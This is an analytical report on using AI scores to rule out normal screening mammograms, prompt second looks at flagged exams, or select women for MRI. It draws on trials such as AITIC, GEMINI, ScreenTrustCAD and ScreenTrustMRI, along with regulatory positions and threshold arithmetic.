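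The AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more carcinomas in situ, an early stage in which the cancer is still confined to the ducts or lobules where it began. These percentages are consistent with 16 extra invasive cancers and 14 extra carcinomas in situ. Some carcinomas in situ would never have harmed the woman, so finding more of them is a smaller benefit than finding more invasive cancers. A better test would be whether fewer women develop interval cancers, but a paired design cannot measure this because women recalled under either strategy had further tests. A cancer that only one strategy found therefore could not later appear as an interval cancer for the other.

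### Why detection rose

Rule-out did cost cancers in AITIC. The standard strategy found 24 that the AI strategy missed, and the AI had cleared 11 of these without a reading. The other 13 were in exams that two radiologists read with AI support and did not recall. In return, the AI strategy found 54 cancers that the standard strategy missed. These counts allow the results for unread and retained exams to be separated:

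| | Exams | Cancers found by standard reading | Cancers found by AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 1 to 7 (unread in the AI strategy) | 19,917 | 11 | 0 |
| Scored 8 to 10 (read in both) | 11,384 | 187 | 228 |
| Total | 31,301 | 198 | 228 |

If the researchers had simulated rule-out on the standard readings, they would have counted 187 detected cancers instead of 198, a loss of 11 (5.6%). The loss occurred in the trial too, but it was outweighed because AI-supported reading of the retained exams found 41 more cancers than standard reading of the same exams.

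The trial cannot show what caused the improvement in the retained exams. The radiologists had the AI's help in interpreting the images, and they knew they were reading a selected group, in which 2% of women had a cancer that one of the strategies found. Recalls rose, which suggests that the radiologists became more willing to recall women, and either factor could have caused this.

The trial also does not show that rule-out is better than using the same AI support for every exam, as the Córdoba programme had already done. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) covers a year of AI-supported double reading there, which ended as the trial began. Compared with that practice, rule-out would probably have missed some cancers, since supported readers would have found most of the 11 cancers and perhaps a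 few others among the low-scoring exams. The gain in detection came with the AI support and the reduction in readings with rule-out, and a programme could adopt either one alone.

The AI strategy still missed few cancers relative to the number of readings it avoided. It avoided 3,600 readings for each of the 11 cancers, compared with 1,370 when Mirai removed 36% of exams in San Francisco. Ten of the 11 were cancers that only one of the two standard readers had spotted, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), so they were probably hard to see. ScreenPoint makes Transpara, and its article compares 11 cancers missed with the AI to 54 missed without it. The first figure should be 24, because the AI strategy also missed the 13 in exams that radiologists read.

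Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis exams. The AI cleared about 9,150 tomosynthesis exams, so it missed roughly one known cancer per 1,000 cleared, compared with about one per 5,400 for two-dimensional mammography. Eleven cancers are too few for a precise comparison, but a split this uneven would occur by chance only a few times in a hundred. One possible explanation is that radiologists can see faint distortions on tomosynthesis that this version of the software did not detect. A programme that uses both types of imaging may need a separate threshold for each. The investigators called for more research on how AI performs with tomosynthesis.

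### When there is only one reader

A programme with double reading can cut work without leaving any exam unread by having one radiologist read each low-scoring exam and two read each of the others, as the Swedish MASAI trial did. In Córdoba, that would have taken 42,685 readings, 32% fewer than double reading every exam. The other half of AITIC's reduction came from dropping the remaining human reading of low-scoring exams.

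A lone reader would probably have caught about 6 of the 11 cancers, because ten of them had been spotted by only one reader, and each of those had an even chance of going to that reader. Dropping the last reading therefore saved about 19,900 readings and missed about 6 cancers, or about 3,300 readings saved per cancer missed.

In the United States, one radiologist reads each exam, so no human sees an exam that rule-out removes, and the AI is the woman's only safeguard. The expected loss of cancers is still smaller than in a double-reading programme, because a single radiologist would have missed some of them anyway.

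Rule-out also has more false alarms to remove in St. Louis than in the UK exams. In Pedemonte and colleagues' simulation, it cancelled nearly a third of the false alarms in St. Louis and, at the same threshold, 17.1% of those in the UK exams.

Having humans read a sample of the cleared exams would do little to detect missed cancers. A 5% sample of Córdoba's cleared exams is about 1,000 exams, which would have only about a 50% chance of containing a cancer that radiologists could see. The sample could still show that images had become blurred or that the AI was clearing exams of an unexpected kind. To measure missed cancers, a programme would need a much larger sample or would have to wait for interval cancers.

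### Normal chest X-rays

Outside screening, radiologists also spend much of their time on images that turn out to show nothing, including chest X-rays. In 2024 a Danish team led by Louis Plesner tested whether a commercial AI could automatically report unremarkable chest X-rays, using images from 1,961 hospital patients, of which about 37% were unremarkable. When set to catch at least 98% of abnormal X-rays, the AI correctly cleared between 24.5% and 52.7% of the unremarkable ones, depending on how cautious the threshold was.

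The workload saving was much smaller than those percentages. Most of the hospital patients had something abnormal on their X-ray, so even the least cautious of these settings would have removed only about a fifth of all the images. In breast screening, where nearly everyone is healthy, an AI with the same specificity would remove about half.

The team also found that when they set the AI to miss as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists' reports did, its misses were more often serious, so comparing the number of misses was not enough. A chest X-ray can show dozens of conditions, from an old scar to a collapsed lung, and a threshold on a single score treats them all the same. Screening mammography has one main target, which makes its errors easier to compare.

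Newer products also include tools that draft reports. In June 2026 the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts preliminary text for chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency and a faster review, but it does not authorise the product for sale. A draft report also differs from a final report that no radiologist checks.

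### What regulators allow

The FDA's rules for mammography software assume that a radiologist reads every exam. The agency's rule on triage software does not let a device remove exams from the reading queue. Its order on detection software, as quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*, describes a device "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist". The official description of the triage product MammoSightAI, as published by Innolitics, also makes the radiologist responsible for reviewing each exam.

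Most radiology software reaches the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, including having the same intended use. A rule-out device for mammograms would have a new intended use, so its maker would probably need to take a more demanding route.

The FDA has shown little willingness to loosen oversight of existing products. In April 2026 it rejected Harrison.ai's petition to conditionally exempt four kinds of radiology AI, including triage software, from 510(k) review. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the petition argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe or effective. The FDA answered that a reader may not know the true diagnosis until after the software has contributed to a mistake, and that establishing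 the diagnosis after a screening mammogram often requires a biopsy. This objection is stronger for rule-out, where no radiologist sees the image.

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) reports that American practices receive no dedicated payment for checking that an AI continues to work as intended, and that small practices may be unable to do it. The college, which represents more than 40,000 doctors and physicists, asked the FDA to require makers of any exempted product to take part in an independent national registry that would detect falling performance. It described the purpose of such devices as "augmenting—rather than substituting for—expert clinical judgment".

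On September 2, 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced that its system had received a CE certificate, which products need for sale in the European Union, to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. Its chief executive, Jonas Muff, calls it the first breast-screening AI with such clearance, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). The certificate does not oblige any screening programme to use the system this way. When the results of the AITIC trial appeared, ScreenPoint stated that neither the FDA clearance nor the CE certificate for Transpara, the software used in the trial, covered rule-out.

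Vara pairs its system with software that monitors each screening site. The software tracks the AI's operating point, changes of mammography machine, and detection and recall rates. If a measure leaves its permitted range, the software can stop automatic clearance and send all exams back to radiologists. This could catch the kind of shift that Pedemonte and colleagues found between machines, but it would be slower to catch a type of cancer that the AI consistently scores low.

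Vara's main clinical evidence comes from Germany, where its AI has been used in the national screening programme since 2019. Until the new certificate, a radiologist was responsible for reviewing every mammogram, so this evidence does not directly show what happens when no radiologist reads an exam.

The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that studies support AI as a second reader and a way to reduce workload, but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. It covers work published up to 2025, so it does not include AITIC. The review estimates that an AI with a typical AUC of 0.89 could have one from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting, and recommends that each programme first test a system on its own patients. AITIC tested one version of one product at a single Spanish screening unit.

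## Rule-in in use: recall, second look or further test for AI-flagged patients

Rule-in affects women whose exams the radiologists read as normal but the AI flagged as suspicious. A programme can recall such a woman at once, ask a radiologist to look at her exam again, or offer her a more sensitive test, such as magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). For the same flagged exams, the choice affects how many cancers the programme finds and strongly affects how many healthy women it sends for tests. Programmes that use rule-in in practice have mostly chosen the second look.

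### The arithmetic of a second look

The reviewer sees only exams that the AI flagged and the ordinary reading did not recall, and she recalls some of those women. Call the share of flagged cancers that she accepts q₁, and the share of flagged exams without cancer that she accepts q₀. The accuracy of the whole process is then:

- Sensitivity = radiologist sensitivity + q₁ × [AI sensitivity × (1 − radiologist sensitivity) − c₁]
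- False-positive fraction = radiologist false-positive fraction + q₀ × [AI false-positive fraction × (1 − radiologist false-positive fraction) − c₀]

Each square bracket is the share of women whom only the AI flags, and c₁ and c₀ are the covariances from earlier. If the reviewer rejects every flag, q₁ and q₀ are zero and the result is the same as for the radiologist alone, while accepting every flag makes both equal to one and gives the same result as direct recall. Any other reviewer falls between these two cases on both sensitivity and specificity.

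In the invented example, with the AI and the radiologist independent, the bracketed terms are 9% and 2.8%. The reviewer described earlier, who accepts two thirds of the flagged cancers and a quarter of the false alarms, therefore has a sensitivity of 91% and a false-positive fraction of 8.7%.

On a plot of sensitivity against the false-positive fraction, a reviewer who accepted flags at random would fall on the straight line between the radiologist alone and direct recall, and a reviewer with any skill would fall above it. The number of false alarms per extra cancer is the direct-recall figure multiplied by q₀ ÷ q₁, which in the example reduces it from 38 to 14.

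But in the example the reviewer also rejects 2.4 cancers along with 205 false alarms, or 86 false alarms for each cancer. At the American exchange rate of 162 false alarms per cancer, recalling every flagged woman would therefore be better. With the more realistic correlations of 0.5 and 0.2, the reviewer rejects about 164 false alarms for each cancer, and the two options are nearly equal. The case for a second look is stronger in programmes that tolerate fewer false alarms or have little spare capacity in their assessment clinics.

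### The GEMINI study

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) tested a second look on women in the regular NHS screening service in Aberdeen between February and October 2023. The study, GEMINI, used Mia, a commercial AI system. The readers and the arbitrator worked as usual, without seeing Mia's result. If they did not recall a woman but Mia scored her exam above its threshold, two or three senior readers reviewed the exam again.

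These reviewers saw outlines around up to three areas in each image that Mia had flagged as suspicious. They were told to recall women with subtle changes as well as those with obviously suspicious ones.

The analysis covers 10,889 women. A software fault kept the images of another 4,992 from reaching the AI, but the readers' recall and detection rates were almost the same in that group, so the loss probably did not distort the results. Mia could not process about one exam in ten because it accepts only exams with exactly four standard images.

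Mia flagged 1,345 women (12.4%) whom the readers had not recalled. The reviewers recalled 55 of them, 11 of whom had cancer. The next table compares this with routine double reading and with the calculated results of direct recall. The figure of 485 routine recalls is calculated from the rates in the paper.

| | Routine double reading | With the second look | With direct recall |
|---|---|---|---|
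| Women recalled | 485 | 540 | 1,830 |
| Recall rate | 4.5% | 5.0% | 16.8% |
| Cancers found | 106 | 117 | At least 117 |
| False positives | 379 | 423 | At most 1,713 |

The second look raised detection by 10.4% and recalls by 11.3%. It added 4.0 false positives for each extra cancer, close to the 3.6 for each cancer found by routine reading. Direct recall would have nearly quadrupled the number of women recalled and added up to 121 false positives for each extra cancer. Direct recall might have found some cancers that the reviewers dismissed, but the assessment clinic would have had to see 1,345 more women in about seven months.

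Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive. The other four were carcinomas in situ, three of them high-grade. In four of the 11 cases, the exam had already gone to arbitration and the arbitrator had decided against recall, so the AI flag reopened that decision.

### What the reviewers did with the flags

A member of the study team timed the reviews with a stopwatch.

| Time for the review | Exams | Women recalled | Cancers |
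|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The reviewers rejected most flags within half a minute and spent longer on the women they recalled. About 90% of the reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading, which averages 59 seconds. Every review still adds reading time because it comes on top of two ordinary readings, although de Vries and colleagues conclude that the second look does not increase overall reading time.

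By the researchers' own count, a second look by one person adds 6% to the number of readings, and each further reviewer adds about the same again. The increase in reading time is smaller, at about 3% for one reviewer and 10% for three. This assumes that each review lasted the midpoint of its time band, which gives a total of about 12 hours, compared with about 357 hours for two ordinary readings of every exam.

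The reviewers looked at 122 exams for each extra cancer detected, about a tenth of the 1,200 readings that the Dutch second reader needed.

The reviewers gave these reasons for not recalling the other 1,290 women:

| Reason for dismissal | Share |
|---|---|
| No notable change since an earlier mammogram | 53.6% |
| Benign features in the marked area | 30.2% |
| Calcified blood vessels | 7.0% |
| Scar or change from earlier surgery | 2.6% |
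| No lesion visible | 2.4% |
| Earlier tests of the same area found no cancer | 1.6% |

More than half of the dismissals relied on earlier images, which Mia did not use. A version that compared exams over time might remove many of those flags before anyone had to review them. This benefit is uncertain, because the Norwegian tomosynthesis study found that earlier exams made no significant difference to another system's AUC.

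Mia also flagged more women than planned. The researchers had set its threshold on older data from the same site, where Mia would have recalled 13.0% of women, but in GEMINI it would have recalled 14.6%. The maker recommended recalibrating before the study, but there was no time. In a simulation, a stricter threshold would have cut the reviews from 1,345 to 896 and the extra recalls from 55 to 45, while still finding 10 of the 11 cancers.

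### Paying for the second look

GEMINI's second look was live, but Mia also scored every exam in the background, so the researchers could simulate other uses. They had specified 17 workflows before collecting data. Two used only the second look, at different thresholds. Five used Mia for some of the second reader's work, and ten combined both uses. The thresholds ran from OP1, which flags the fewest women, to OP4, which flags the most. The live second look used OP2.

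de Vries and colleagues call the five workflows "triage", but none of them is rule-out, since a human reads every exam at least once. In the version called "triage negatives", the second reader drops out when Mia and the first reader both find the exam normal. In plain "triage", the second reader also drops out when both would recall the woman.

| Workflow | Cancers found | Recalls | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
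| Second look at OP2 (live) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Second look at OP1 | +9.4% | +9.3% | +4% |
| Triage negatives at OP3 | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Triage at OP1 | One fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
| Triage negatives at OP3 and second look at OP2 (primary) | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

The effects of the primary workflow are nearly the sum of the effects of its two parts. Without a second reader on the agreed normal exams, the programme avoids the false alarms that only this reader would have raised, which offsets the 55 recalls from the second look. The saved readings also far outnumber the 1,345 reviews. The workload saving would be 25% with two reviewers for each flagged exam and 19% with three, as GEMINI sometimes used.

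Three other combinations raised cancer detection by 8.5% to 9.4%, cut recalls by 2.9% to 5.6%, improved predictive value and saved 33% to 36% of readings. The remaining six detected 6.6% to 10.4% more cancers and saved 19% to 40.1% of readings, but raised recalls by 2.7% to 12.0%.

Only the extra detections came from live use. The savings assume that the first reader would read the same way if she knew that often nobody would read after her. They also apply only to exams that Mia can process. If a tenth of women still need two human readers, the primary workflow's saving falls from 31% to about 28%. A programme with single reading has no second reader to drop, so a second look adds to its total work.

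### Review panels in Stockholm and Germany

The first live test of AI as an additional reader took place in Hungary. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023) describes how four screening sites there kept their double reading and sent exams that only the AI had flagged to one more arbitrator. This found 7% more cancers than double reading alone.

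In ScreenTrustCAD, a much larger trial at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022, two radiologists and Lunit's AI system, Insight, each read every exam independently. A flag from any one of them sent the exam to a consensus discussion without a separate review, and radiologists there decided whether to recall the woman. According to AuntMinnie, all three readers found 269 cancers among 55,581 women, compared with 250 for the two radiologists, 261 for one radiologist with the AI, and 246 for the AI alone. The figure for all three readers is therefore also a result of rule-in with a human check.

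In a follow-up analysis, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025) broke down the consensus decisions by who had flagged the exam. For 1,886 women, only the AI had flagged the exam. The panel recalled 86 of them, of whom 19 had cancer, which is the difference between 250 and 269.

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added Transpara to double reading in the same way at a German screening unit with six sites. Any exam with the top score of 10 went to the consensus meeting, where the two original readers and a programme director could see the AI's result. The meeting's caseload grew from 1,403 to 2,264 exams.

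| | GEMINI | ScreenTrustCAD | Lehnen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 10,889 | 54,991 | 15,356 |
| Flagged only by the AI | 1,345 (12.4%) | 1,886 (3.4%) | 861 (5.6%) |
| Recalled after review | 55 (4.1%) | 86 (4.6%) | 149 (17.3%) |
| Extra cancers | 11 | 19 | 10 |
| Extra cancers per 1,000 women | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Reviews per extra cancer | 122 | 99 | 86 |
| False positives per extra cancer | 4.0 | 3.5 | 13.9 |
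| Recall rate without AI | 4.5% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Recall rate with second look | 5.0% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Recall rate with direct recall | 16.8% | 5.7% | 10.1% |

The number of reviews per extra cancer is similar in all three, although the AI flagged nearly four times as large a share of women in Aberdeen as in Stockholm. Women in Aberdeen are also screened only every three years, which gives more cancers time to become visible between screens.

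False positives differ more between the studies. The German panel accepted 17% of the AI's flags, about four times the share in the other two studies, and had more than three times as many false positives for each extra cancer found. Its AI flags were at least as likely to be cancers as Mia's, so the panel's readiness to recall probably explains the difference. The selectivity of a second look therefore depends on the reviewers, some of whom may accept a wrong flag because the AI raised it.

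All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found in the German study were of a slow-growing, hormone-sensitive type, and five were no larger than a centimetre. The authors acknowledge a worry about overdiagnosis, meaning the discovery of cancers that would never have caused harm. The AI also missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, four of them triple-negative, an aggressive type. The programme lost none of the 13 because rule-in keeps all of the radiologists' recalls.

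### Programmes with one reader

The term in square brackets in the formula is the share of cancers that the ordinary reading misses, so a second look should add more where one radiologist reads alone than where two do.

In *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026), 96 radiologists at 109 US sites read tomosynthesis exams with AI marks. If the radiologist did not recall the woman but the AI score was above a threshold, a breast specialist reviewed the exam. The specialist sent any concerns back to the first radiologist, who made the final decision.

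The reviews covered 8.0% of 208,891 exams. Compared with 370,692 exams before the change, detection rose by 21.6%, from 4.6 to 5.6 cancers per 1,000, and the recall rate rose from 10.6% to 11.1%. That is about five extra false positives for each extra cancer. The paper cites an estimate that double reading every American exam would raise detection by only 11%.

The study cannot separate the effect of the second look from that of the AI marks the first radiologist saw, and it compares two periods instead of randomising women. Most of its authors work for DeepHealth, which makes the software. Adjusting for age, density, ethnicity and the individual radiologist did not reduce the gain in detection, so a change in patient mix probably does not explain it.

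*Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a further analysis by DeepHealth researchers. With the workflow, detection by 60 general radiologists rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 exams and their recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4%, which is about ten false positives for each extra cancer. The workflow made no significant difference to detection by 35 breast specialists. This fits the formula, since a better first reader leaves fewer cancers for the review to find. In an accompanying editorial, Simone Schiaffino and Andrea Cozzi questioned how efficient the review step was.

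The second look can take place during the first reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes a German programme in which the software prompts radiologists to reconsider an exam they have just called normal if the AI rated it highly suspicious.

In a French variation, AI narrows an existing second look. A second radiologist in the French programme rereads exams that the first has called normal or benign. Tourasse and colleagues (2026) tested AI as a "safety-net reader" for these exams, in a study that Yao and Chae discuss alongside the Norwegian one. According to its registration on the trial database MedPath, the study used exams from six radiology centres in 2015 to 2019, so that two years of follow-up would be available.

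Murphy's *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* covers 55,589 exams, 76.6% of which the AI rated as low risk. The study counted 183 additional recalls, which led to 12 cancer diagnoses, one of them in the low-risk group. Murphy credits the recalls to the AI, but the AI would not have recalled a woman whose exam it rated low risk, so the recalls almost certainly came from the human second readers.

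On that interpretation, the second readers read 55,589 exams to find 12 cancers, or about 4,600 exams per cancer. If they had read only the 23.3% that the AI did not rate low risk, they would have read about 13,000 exams and found 11 cancers, or about 1,200 exams per cancer. This would miss one cancer and save 77% of second readings compared with current French practice, but would find 11 more cancers than a single reading. The same workflow can therefore look like rule-out or rule-in, depending on what a programme does now.

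The threshold is much lower than in GEMINI, and the reviewers would have to look at nearly a quarter of all exams instead of an eighth. The calculation also assumes that second readers would recognise the same cancers in a preselected set of exams.

### Cancers that the reviewer dismissed

A second look allows a reviewer to dismiss a cancer that the AI correctly flagged, whereas direct recall does not. The woman then receives a normal result. She is no worse off than in a programme without AI, which would not have recalled her either, but she loses the benefit of rule-in.

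GEMINI does not yet have a count of these cancers because follow-up for interval cancers is incomplete, so one value in the formula is unknown. The reviewers accepted about 3% of the false alarms, but the share of flagged cancers they accepted could be anything up to 100%.

Kelly and colleagues' test of Google's system allows a rough estimate of q₁. About 9.7 women in every 1,000 had a cancer that was found between screens or at the next round, and the AI had flagged about a quarter of their original exams. At the same rates, it would have flagged about 26 such cancers among GEMINI's 10,889 women. The reviewers found 11, so they would have dismissed about 15, putting q₁ near 40%. However, GEMINI used a different system, Mia, and Google's system had marked the right place in only a little over half of the flagged exams.

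A second study from the same Google project counted dismissed flags directly. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes how 22 accredited readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 old exams drawn from those of 45,602 women. In one arm, they saw the opinions of the two original readers. In the other, the AI replaced the second reader, and they saw its result and marks. The researchers used 39 months of follow-up to determine which recalls had been right.

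The arbitrators overruled the AI's correct recall of 93 women with cancer, or 2.0 per 1,000 women screened. That is twice the gain of 1.0 per 1,000 in GEMINI. Most of the 93 women had interval or next-round cancers, which are hard to see.

This may explain why the project's workflow with AI as second reader was, after arbitration, only about as sensitive as the workflow with two humans, even though the AI detected more cancers than the first human reader. Kelly and colleagues reported 9.33 cancers detected per 1,000 women for the AI and 7.54 for the reader. Part of the AI's advantage seems to have been lost when people reviewed its flags, but arbitration also removed many of its false alarms.

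ScreenTrustCAD suggests the same, but it lacks the follow-up needed to confirm this. The consensus panel recalled 14.2% of women whose exams only one radiologist had flagged, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. It recalled 4.6% of women whose exams only the AI had flagged, and 22% of those recalled had cancer.

| Who flagged the exam | Exams | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
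| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The panel was three times as likely to act on a radiologist's flag as on the AI's, yet the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, Dembrower and colleagues conclude that radiologists rely less on the AI than on a colleague and that this may hide some of its benefit. Another explanation they offer is that exams flagged only by the AI contain signs that radiologists find less obvious.

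We cannot tell from the counts which of these is true. The 22% covers only the women the panel chose to recall, and the panel may have picked out the few visible cancers and correctly rejected nearly all the other flags. If it had recalled 14.2% of the AI's flags, it would have recalled about 180 more women, and only their later diagnoses could show how many had cancer. The researchers planned to check this by examining interval cancers after the follow-up period.

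In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, Norwegian radiologists examined how many dismissed cancers a careful reviewer could have recognised. They reviewed women who developed an interval cancer after a mammogram with the AI's top score and, for 120 such cancers, compared the AI's marks with where the cancer later appeared.

| Finding on the original mammogram | Interval cancers |
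|---|---|
| AI marked the right place; cancer clearly visible | 13 |
| AI marked the right place; significant but minimal signs | 12 |
| AI marked the right place; faint, non-specific signs | 31 |
| AI marked the right place; no visible sign | 37 |
| AI marked another place | 27 |

A reviewer would have had a fair chance of finding the 25 cancers (21%) in the first two groups. This is probably an overestimate, because the radiologists knew where the cancer had appeared. Even with that knowledge, they could see nothing at the marked spot for 37 women.

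Tomosynthesis may make little difference here. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers and judged that 18 had been visible enough to have a good chance of detection. The AI had marked the right place in 16 of the 46 and a wrong place in 11.

More training for reviewers, or more trust in the AI, could therefore catch only some of the dismissed cancers. A radiologist who recalled women for AI marks where she could see no abnormality would in effect be doing direct recall, with its false positives. To find the rest, a programme needs a test that can detect cancers the mammogram does not show.

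### MRI for women with a high score

MRI with an injected contrast agent detects many cancers that mammography misses, and dense tissue does not reduce its sensitivity. But it costs far more and needs staff and scanners that most programmes lack. The Dutch DENSE trial offered it to women with extremely dense breasts, about 8% to 10% of the population, and interval cancers fell by more than 80% among those who had the scan. European specialists have recommended MRI for such women since 2022, but no national programme had adopted it when Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the position in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*.

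An AI score can select women for MRI instead. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes a simulation of this on mammograms from 2009 to 2015. ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial at the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, then tried it on patients. Its software, AISmartDensity, combines three models, which estimate a woman's underlying risk, the chance that her tissue is hiding a tumour, and the presence of suspicious signs. Unlike an ordinary detection score, the combined score can be high even when there is no suspicious spot for a radiologist to review.

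Salim and colleagues scored the mammograms of 59,354 women between April 2021 and April 2023. The 4,103 women (6.9%) with the highest scores and a negative result qualified for the trial. The team invited 3,821 of them, and 1,315 agreed. The team randomly assigned 663 to be offered MRI, of whom 559 had the scan, and the other 652 to no extra test.

The 559 scans found 36 cancers, or 64.4 per 1,000, compared with 16.5 per 1,000 in DENSE. Radiologists judged that 95 scans needed further work-up, so there were at most 59 false alarms, or 1.6 for each cancer. Those 59 include 24 women whose findings doctors could not biopsy, most of whom were still being followed. The invasive tumours had a median size of 13 mm, and 5 of the 36 cancers were purely in situ.

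Screening mammography in Stockholm finds about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, based on ScreenTrustCAD. An MRI scan for AI-flagged women could therefore cost about 13 times as much as a screening mammogram for the same cost per cancer found.

The trial's main outcome, published in the *Lancet* on November 30, 2026, was the rate of what the researchers call early detection failure. This covers interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had spread to lymph nodes, within 27 months of the original screen. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports 4.8 failures per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 without it. Interval cancers fell by 19.4 per 1,000, compared with 4.1 per 1,000 in DENSE.

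For roughly every 47 women in the MRI group, one avoided a late diagnosis. This is much stronger evidence than any second-look study provides, since it shows that earlier detection replaced later, worse diagnoses. The rates correspond to only about 3 failures in the MRI group and 17 in the comparison group, though, with about 650 women in each.

The lower rate also probably leaves out cancers that the trial's MRI scans found. The interim results already included three MRI-detected cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes, and about a quarter of the tumours measured 17 mm or more. Counting all of these as failures would have put the rate well above 4.8. The comparison therefore shows how few dangerous cancers appeared after a clear MRI, though some of the cancers MRI found were no longer early.

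The gain from a programme would depend on uptake. Only 34% of the invited women joined the trial, and 16% of those assigned to MRI did not have it. If a programme offered MRI to every eligible woman and uptake matched those rates, it would find about 1.3 extra cancers per 1,000 women screened, not much more than with GEMINI's second look. If all eligible women had the scan, it would find about 4.5 per 1,000, assuming that women who declined had cancer as often as those who accepted. Some women may have declined because joining gave them only an even chance of an MRI, so a routine offer might attract more.

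The choice of score also matters. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mirai shows promise for detecting interval breast cancers* reports that following up the 20% of women with the highest Mirai scores could find more than 40% of interval cancers. About 30 in every 10,000 English women have an interval cancer, so further tests on 2,000 women could find about 12 of these cancers, or 6 per 1,000 tests. MRI would also find some cancers that would otherwise be found at the next screen, so its full yield would be higher. However, a programme with few scanners could not start by scanning a fifth of all women.

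A second look could reduce the number of MRI scans. Salim and colleagues suggest that radiologists might first reread the mammograms of everyone with a very high AISmartDensity score, and they planned a reader study to test this. If the reread found a visible cancer, the woman could go straight to biopsy. Cancelling the MRI after a normal reread would be a mistake, because the scan is most useful for cancers that a radiologist cannot see on the mammogram.

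## Using a low and a high threshold together

Rule-in finds extra cancers but adds false alarms and usually reading work, while rule-out misses some cancers but reduces false alarms and usually reading work. A programme can use both by setting two thresholds on the same AI score, which divides the exams into three bands. Exams in the low band get less reading than usual or none, those in the middle band get the ordinary reading, and those in the high band get extra attention, such as a second look, compulsory arbitration or direct recall.

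### The arithmetic of three bands

Call the AI score s, the low threshold L and the high threshold H. Let R be 1 if the radiologist would recall the woman and 0 if not. In the strictest version, nobody reads the low band and the programme recalls everyone in the high band. It therefore recalls a woman if her score is above H, or if her score lies between the thresholds and the radiologist recalls her:

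- Sensitivity = P(s > H | cancer) + P(L < s ≤ H and R = 1 | cancer)
- False-positive fraction = P(s > H | no cancer) + P(L < s ≤ H and R = 1 | no cancer)

Subtracting the radiologist's own sensitivity, P(R = 1 | cancer), leaves the change that the AI makes:

- Change in sensitivity = P(s > H and R = 0 | cancer) − P(s ≤ L and R = 1 | cancer)

The false-positive fraction changes in the same way, but is calculated among women without cancer. The first term is the increase from rule-in, and the second is the decrease from rule-out. No woman's score can be in both bands, so the total change is exactly the sum of the two effects, however much the AI and the radiologist agree.

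The invented example of 10,000 women therefore needs no new calculation. Its rule-out AI had 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity, and its rule-in AI had 60% sensitivity and 97% specificity. If these are two settings of one system, the net effects are as follows.

| Change from the radiologist alone | Low threshold | High threshold | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, if independent | −3.4 | +7.2 | +3.8 |
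| Cancers found, correlations of 0.5 and 0.2 | −2.0 | +3.4 | +1.4 |
| False positives, if independent | −476 | +274 | −202 |
| False positives, correlations of 0.5 and 0.2 | −359 | +248 | −111 |

Under independence, sensitivity rises from 85% to 89.8% and specificity from 92% to 94.0%. Radiologists read 3,698 exams instead of 10,000.

### When one threshold pays for the other

If the AI and the radiologist are independent, sensitivity rises when the ratio of cancers in the high band to cancers in the low band exceeds the ratio of cancers the radiologist finds to cancers she misses. In the example, these ratios are 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12 and 0.85 ÷ 0.15 = 5.7, so sensitivity rises. Under the same assumption, the false-positive fraction falls when the ratio of healthy women in the low band to healthy women in the high band exceeds the ratio of healthy women the radiologist clears to those she recalls.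 These ratios are 0.60 ÷ 0.03 = 20 and 0.92 ÷ 0.08 = 11.5, so the false-positive fraction falls.

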